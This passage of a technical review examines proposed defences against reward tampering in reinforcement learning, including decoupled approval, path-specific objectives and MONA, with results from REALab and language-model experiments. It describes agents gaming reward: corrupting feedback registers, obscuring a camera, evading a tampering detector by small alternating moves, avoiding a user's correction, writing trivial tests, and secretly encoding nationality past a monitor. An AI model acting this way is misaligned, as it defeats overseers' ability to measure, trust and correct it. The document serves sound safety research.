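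| Safeguard | Steering imagined rollouts | Changing the model's parameters | Choosing the training data | Altering the observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradients and separate losses | open | closed to direct reward-driven updates | open | open |
| Frozen encoder, model and reward predictor | open, and errors stay | closed while frozen | closed while frozen | open |
| Reconstruction or contrastive loss | reduced where data are plentiful | reduced, if the loss keeps what the reward depends on | open | open |
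| Uncertainty penalty or early ending | reduced where the estimate detects the error | open | reduced, because gaps in the data can lower the score | reduced if the model treats the altered view as unfamiliar |
| Short rollouts | reduced for errors that build up | open | open | open |
| Penalty for leaving recorded behaviour | reduced for unusual actions | open | reduced if the policy collects new data | reduced if the recordings contain no tampering |
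| Model trained against the policy | reduced within the plausible set | reward-driven changes lower the score | reduced, because scarce data invite pessimism | open |
| LAMBDA | reduced for listed harms, open for reward | closed to direct reward-driven updates | reduced, because optimism favours trying uncertain options | open unless the cost covers it |

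## Objectives that remove the reason to tamper

Stop-gradients, frozen models and uncertainty penalties do little to keep the robot from taping a photograph over its lens, because the robot still earns reward for doing so. Other proposals change the objective so that an agent gains nothing by influencing the scorer. Their designers mostly had a separate reward program or a human supervisor in mind, and a score computed from a latent state is harder to protect.

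### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Suppose the cleaning robot can rewrite its reward program tonight so that it pays 1 at every step. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive, so it gains from the rewrite. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent still predicts what would follow the rewrite, but it scores the prediction with the program it has now. A room that stays dirty scores 0 under that program, so the rewrite earns nothing. At time k, the agent maximises

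Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over all t > k,

where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward program in force at that time.

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, theoretical agents that can change any part of their own code. They analyse it in a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program starts out rewarding rocks. The agent can step on special tiles to switch the reward for each object between +1 and −1, and a visit to the user sets both rewards to their intended values. What the best policy does depends on the objective:

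- An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- A current-reward agent that considers how a new program would change its later actions avoids both the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- A current-reward agent that ignores such changes has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles. The user corrects its program and it gathers diamonds.

The agent that ignores changes can waste effort. It may push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive the correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. It also does nothing to prepare for a correction it could have foreseen.

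Its indifference to the program rests on two assumptions. The program must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, other agents read the program before deciding whether to cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state and not on later versions of the program. For the agent that considers changes, Everitt and colleagues add that the program must reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the program to learn something from the user's reaction. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure any loss in performance.

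### Adding today's world model

If the reward depends on a belief state, the agent must also use its current model to compute every imagined belief state, as the agent in Claim 9 does. Everitt and colleagues combine this rule with current-reward-function optimisation in one design.

An agent that retrains its model every few steps can follow this rule only roughly, partly because the reward function has to match the encoder at all times. If the developer refits the function after every hundredth encoder update, the function is slightly out of date for the 99 updates in between.

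The critic is a bigger obstacle. At γ = 0.997, the 16 steps of a DreamerV3 rollout account for less than 5 per cent of the discounted return if rewards are constant. The critic estimates the rest, and it learned its estimates while the world model was changing. Suppose an encoder update doubles the entry that defines the reward. The rewards within the rollout double at once, but the critic keeps predicting the old values until it has trained on enough new rollouts. Until then, most of the score comes from earlier models, although the rule is to use the current one.

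Frequent retraining also makes the wasted effort more likely. If cleaning a room takes 500 steps and the model changes every 10, the robot uses fifty versions of the model in turn to judge what counts as clean. Small changes in encoding may do no harm, but a larger one could make the robot undo its own work.

The rule also does not stop an optimiser from adjusting the current encoder to raise the current score, so training with a single objective would still need a stop-gradient or something similar.

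### Learning the reward the designer intended

A different approach treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent maximises its expected reward under that function and uses the user's messages, choices or corrections as evidence about it. The agent cannot change the function because the function is not stored anywhere the agent can reach.

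Suppose the agent in the grid considers it equally likely that the user wants diamonds or rocks. The wanted object is worth 1 and the other −1, so collecting either has an expected value of 0. If the user's answer is correct 90 per cent of the time, hearing "diamonds" raises the probability of diamonds to 0.9, and each diamond is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The agent therefore has a reason to ask. If it forges the answer and knows that a forged answer is not evidence of what the user wants, the probability stays at 0.5 and the agent gains nothing.

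The result depends on the formula the agent uses to judge how strongly each message supports each possible reward function. If the formula gives a forged answer the same weight as a real one, the agent's belief rises to 0.9 without evidence. The agent can't learn this formula from experience, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it. One common choice assumes that users act roughly rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't hold for messages the agent has tampered with. A wrong formula can also lead the agent to dismiss a correction it should accept.

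Direct learning takes a lot of computation because the agent has to simulate what it would learn along every future it considers. A program that settles on a best guess now and plans with it would ignore future corrections, like the current-reward agent that ended up with diamonds. The agent may also seek information in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

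In a latent world model, the designer would have to define the intended reward, and the evidence for it, over vectors whose entries have no fixed meaning. A formula that is correct for the current encoder may be wrong once the encoder changes. The analysis leaves this problem open and reports no experiments.

### Counterfactual reward functions

The designer can specify a safe policy instead of specifying how messages relate to the intended reward. The agent then predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed that policy, and maximises this function with its actual actions. In the grid, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Rewriting its actual reward program does not change this prediction. The agent's only possible reason to influence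 the program is to make it more informative about what would have happened under the safe policy.

The comparison agent in Armstrong and colleagues' grid experiment worked in a similar way, without a learned latent model.

An agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a correction that it needs. Suppose a robot's safe policy is to stay in its charging dock, but it knocks over a vase on its rounds and its owner adds a penalty for breaking things. If the robot had stayed in its dock, the vase would be intact and the owner would not have added the penalty, so the robot disregards it. To guard against such failures, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore future changes to the learning process. The user could then replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

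The method needs an accurate prediction of how the user would have changed the reward function if the agent had followed the safe policy. To make this prediction, the agent must learn what causes the user to change the reward function, and those causes must work the same way under the safe policy as under its own. A world model trained jointly with the policy learns mostly from data the current policy generates. If the robot rarely stays in its dock, the model has few recordings from which to predict how the owner would react, and errors in that prediction make the reward wrong too.

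### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the query. The supervisor's approval reflects how good the query would be in the long run, so the agent can maximise approval one step at a time, with γ = 0. The agent updates its policy only for the query.

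If an agent submitted every plan for approval before carrying it out, the supervisor could judge a tampering action before it corrupted the judgement. Decoupled approval achieves something similar without making the agent wait.

In an example from the paper, a good action deserves an approval of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. Suppose the policy chooses each action half the time.

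| What the feedback concerns | Average feedback on the good action | Average feedback on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| an independently drawn query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With ordinary feedback, tampering receives the whole bonus. With decoupled feedback, both queries receive the average bonus, so the good action keeps its lead of 1. Even if the policy tampered 90 per cent of the time, the good action would average 10 and tampering would average 9.

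The proof for policy-gradient methods follows the same reasoning. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k in state s, and c the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The second term splits into a product because the query is independent of the action that caused c. Its last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so changes to them cancel out. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

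Choosing the query independently of the action at each step is not enough for Q-learning. While the policy favours tampering, the query and the action taken are usually both tampering, so inflated feedback raises the estimated value of tampering. The good action is queried mostly while the policy favours it, when feedback is usually accurate, so its estimated value gets no similar boost. Uesato and colleagues correct this by making larger updates for queries that the policy rarely chooses. They ran each version of the example 100 times. The learned values favoured the good action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and no runs when feedback was on the action taken.

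The guarantee requires accurate approval and a bonus that is the same for every query. A tampering action that raises the approval only for itself violates the second condition. An encoder could cause such an error if the approval were computed from the agent's latent state. If scrubbing deserves 8 and vacuuming 0, an encoder error that adds 5 to both leaves their order unchanged, but one that adds 10 to vacuuming alone makes vacuuming look better than scrubbing. Joint training creates another common cause of the policy's choices and the size of the error, because an encoder update can change both.

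### Tampering in REALab

To test such methods, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a three-dimensional simulation in which all feedback passes through physical objects that the agent can disturb. A typical object, called a register, consists of two blocks, and the distance between them represents a number. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading as well.

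In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor, and the episode ends when it takes the large apple, so it should collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The approval came from a network they had trained with access to the true rewards, and the network did not penalize tampering.

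| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
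| True rewards that the agent could not disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent could gain nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a rough estimate of the accident rate. This baseline matters because, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the registers working. With policy gradients, decoupled approval matched the accident rate, and its return was about 7 per cent below that of the agent with secure rewards.

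Approval without decoupling removed most of the tampering. Agents trained this way gathered apples as intended and did not go out of their way to reach a register, but when they came close to one, they picked it up and carried it because that raised their feedback at once. Decoupling reduced the remaining tampering, though how much it helps may depend on the supervisor. In a second task, where the researchers had trained the approval network to avoid tampering, all the approval agents tampered in at most 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling.

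The detector's failure shows why changing the incentive can work better than punishing the behaviour. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen in training. But an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

These results are averages of two training runs, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps with an automated supervisor. Human approval would be far more expensive, and people may find it hard to judge actions whose results they never see. The agents were also model-free. They used recurrent networks for memory but didn't learn to predict the environment or train in imagined rollouts, so the experiments don't show how decoupled approval would work with a jointly learned latent model.

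### Leaving out reward gained through a protected variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ask the designer to specify the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its ends. They call this part delicate if it is hard to say which of its values are good and if deliberately influencing it could easily do harm, as with a user's political beliefs. The agent then maximises only the reward that its actions bring about by other paths. To calculate that reward, it predicts the results of each action while holding the delicate variable at the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

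They illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent calculates the value of the short path as if the person would still be there after the push. Pushing then has no benefit in the calculation, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent still responds by taking the short path.

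The measured return falls from 10 to 1, which is the intended result if the reward function omits the harm. With a penalty of 11 for barging, the ordinary agent's return would be −1.

Farquhar and colleagues say that several earlier proposals differ mainly in which value they hold fixed. Current-reward-function optimisation keeps the reward program at its present value, and counterfactual reward functions use the value the program would have had under a safe policy. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the default but draws a separate action from it.

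The method assumes that the delicate variable is stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method where this assumption fails, in a news recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues. Showing an article in the simulation increases interest in its topic, so even a recommender that chooses articles at random changes users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues treated those interests as delicate and selected recommenders as if the interests had followed a default course. Interests still drifted, but less than under ordinary selection. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

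The agent also has to estimate what would have happened to the delicate variable. Experiments in the real environment generally can't determine the required effect over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. A learned world model could supply the estimate, but the protection would then depend on the model's accuracy.

### Whether a latent state can be protected

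At first sight, the latent state looks like a good candidate for a delicate variable, because its values are hard to rank and the agent can manipulate them. But if the reward depends on the robot's belief b, honest work also raises the reward through b:

vacuuming → clean floor → image → b → reward.

If the objective holds b at 0.5, vacuuming and taping a photograph over the lens both score 0.5. Protecting the whole latent state therefore removes the agent's reason to clean as well as its reason to tamper.

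The designer has to protect something narrower, possibly the condition of the lens. The objective then needs a variable that represents the lens separately from the floor. A learned encoder may mix the two across many entries, and retraining can redistribute them. Suppose entry 12 represents the lens today and the floor after the next update. An objective that still holds entry 12 fixed then doesn't count the cleaning and leaves the lens unprotected.

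The encoder's weights are a better-defined candidate. The designer can freeze a copy of them and use it to calculate every imagined score, which amounts to the rule of using today's world model. This removes the gain from actions that would change the encoder, but the robot can still feed misleading observations to the encoder it has.

The latent state may also not be stable. Ordinary training on images changes the encoder, so the meaning of a latent entry can drift even if the agent has no incentive to change it, as the users' interests can in the recommender. The experiments of Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem because the person's position and the users' interests were explicit variables with fixed meanings.

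### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build on the other half of the approval method, its one-step horizon. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses each action to maximise

r_now + r_approval,

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Later rewards do not count towards the action. Any long-term planning in the training signal must therefore come from the overseer.

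MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two actions produce an undeserved return that neither could produce alone. Suppose the robot can either tape a photograph over its lens in one step or clean the room in two, and earns 1 per step after doing either. At γ = 0.9, the photograph is worth 9 and cleaning is worth 8.1, so an ordinary agent uses the photograph. Neither first step earns an immediate reward, so under MONA the choice depends on the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives 0.5 for starting to vacuum and nothing for fetching tape, the robot vacuums. This works even if the overseer doesn't know what the tape is for, as long as they see no reason to approve of fetching it.

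Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. This result concerns the incentive from training, and a model that has acquired other goals might still tamper. MONA also does not prevent hacks that gain reward in a single step, and the agent keeps an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action under review.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, which made the code easy to write. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. In the second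 setting, a language model reviewing loan applications could secretly encode an applicant's nationality to get past a monitor. The third was a small grid in which an agent could obstruct a camera and then collect the reward for one block twice.

Farquhar and colleagues report that approval based on noisy foresight can still work well, but that multi-step hacking can return if the approval depends on an action's observed results. If the overseer rated the taping after seeing the spotless image that followed, the robot would again get credit for the later reward.

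This condition is a problem for agents like DreamerV3. The critic would be a convenient source of foresight, but it learns from predicted and recorded returns, so using it would restore the incentive that MONA removes. With an independent overseer and a one-step horizon, the actor no longer needs long imagined rollouts. It could not profit from model errors that take several steps to build up, but it could still exploit a stain that vanishes in the first predicted step. None of the three settings tests this, since the first two use language models and the grid uses tables of values and a small network.

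MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems' unfamiliar strategies posed limited risk. For a cleaning robot, the loss may be small, since people can usually judge whether a proposed action will help to clean a room. But they need to know the state of the room, and an overseer who relies on the robot's estimate of b will approve the wrong actions whenever that estimate is wrong.
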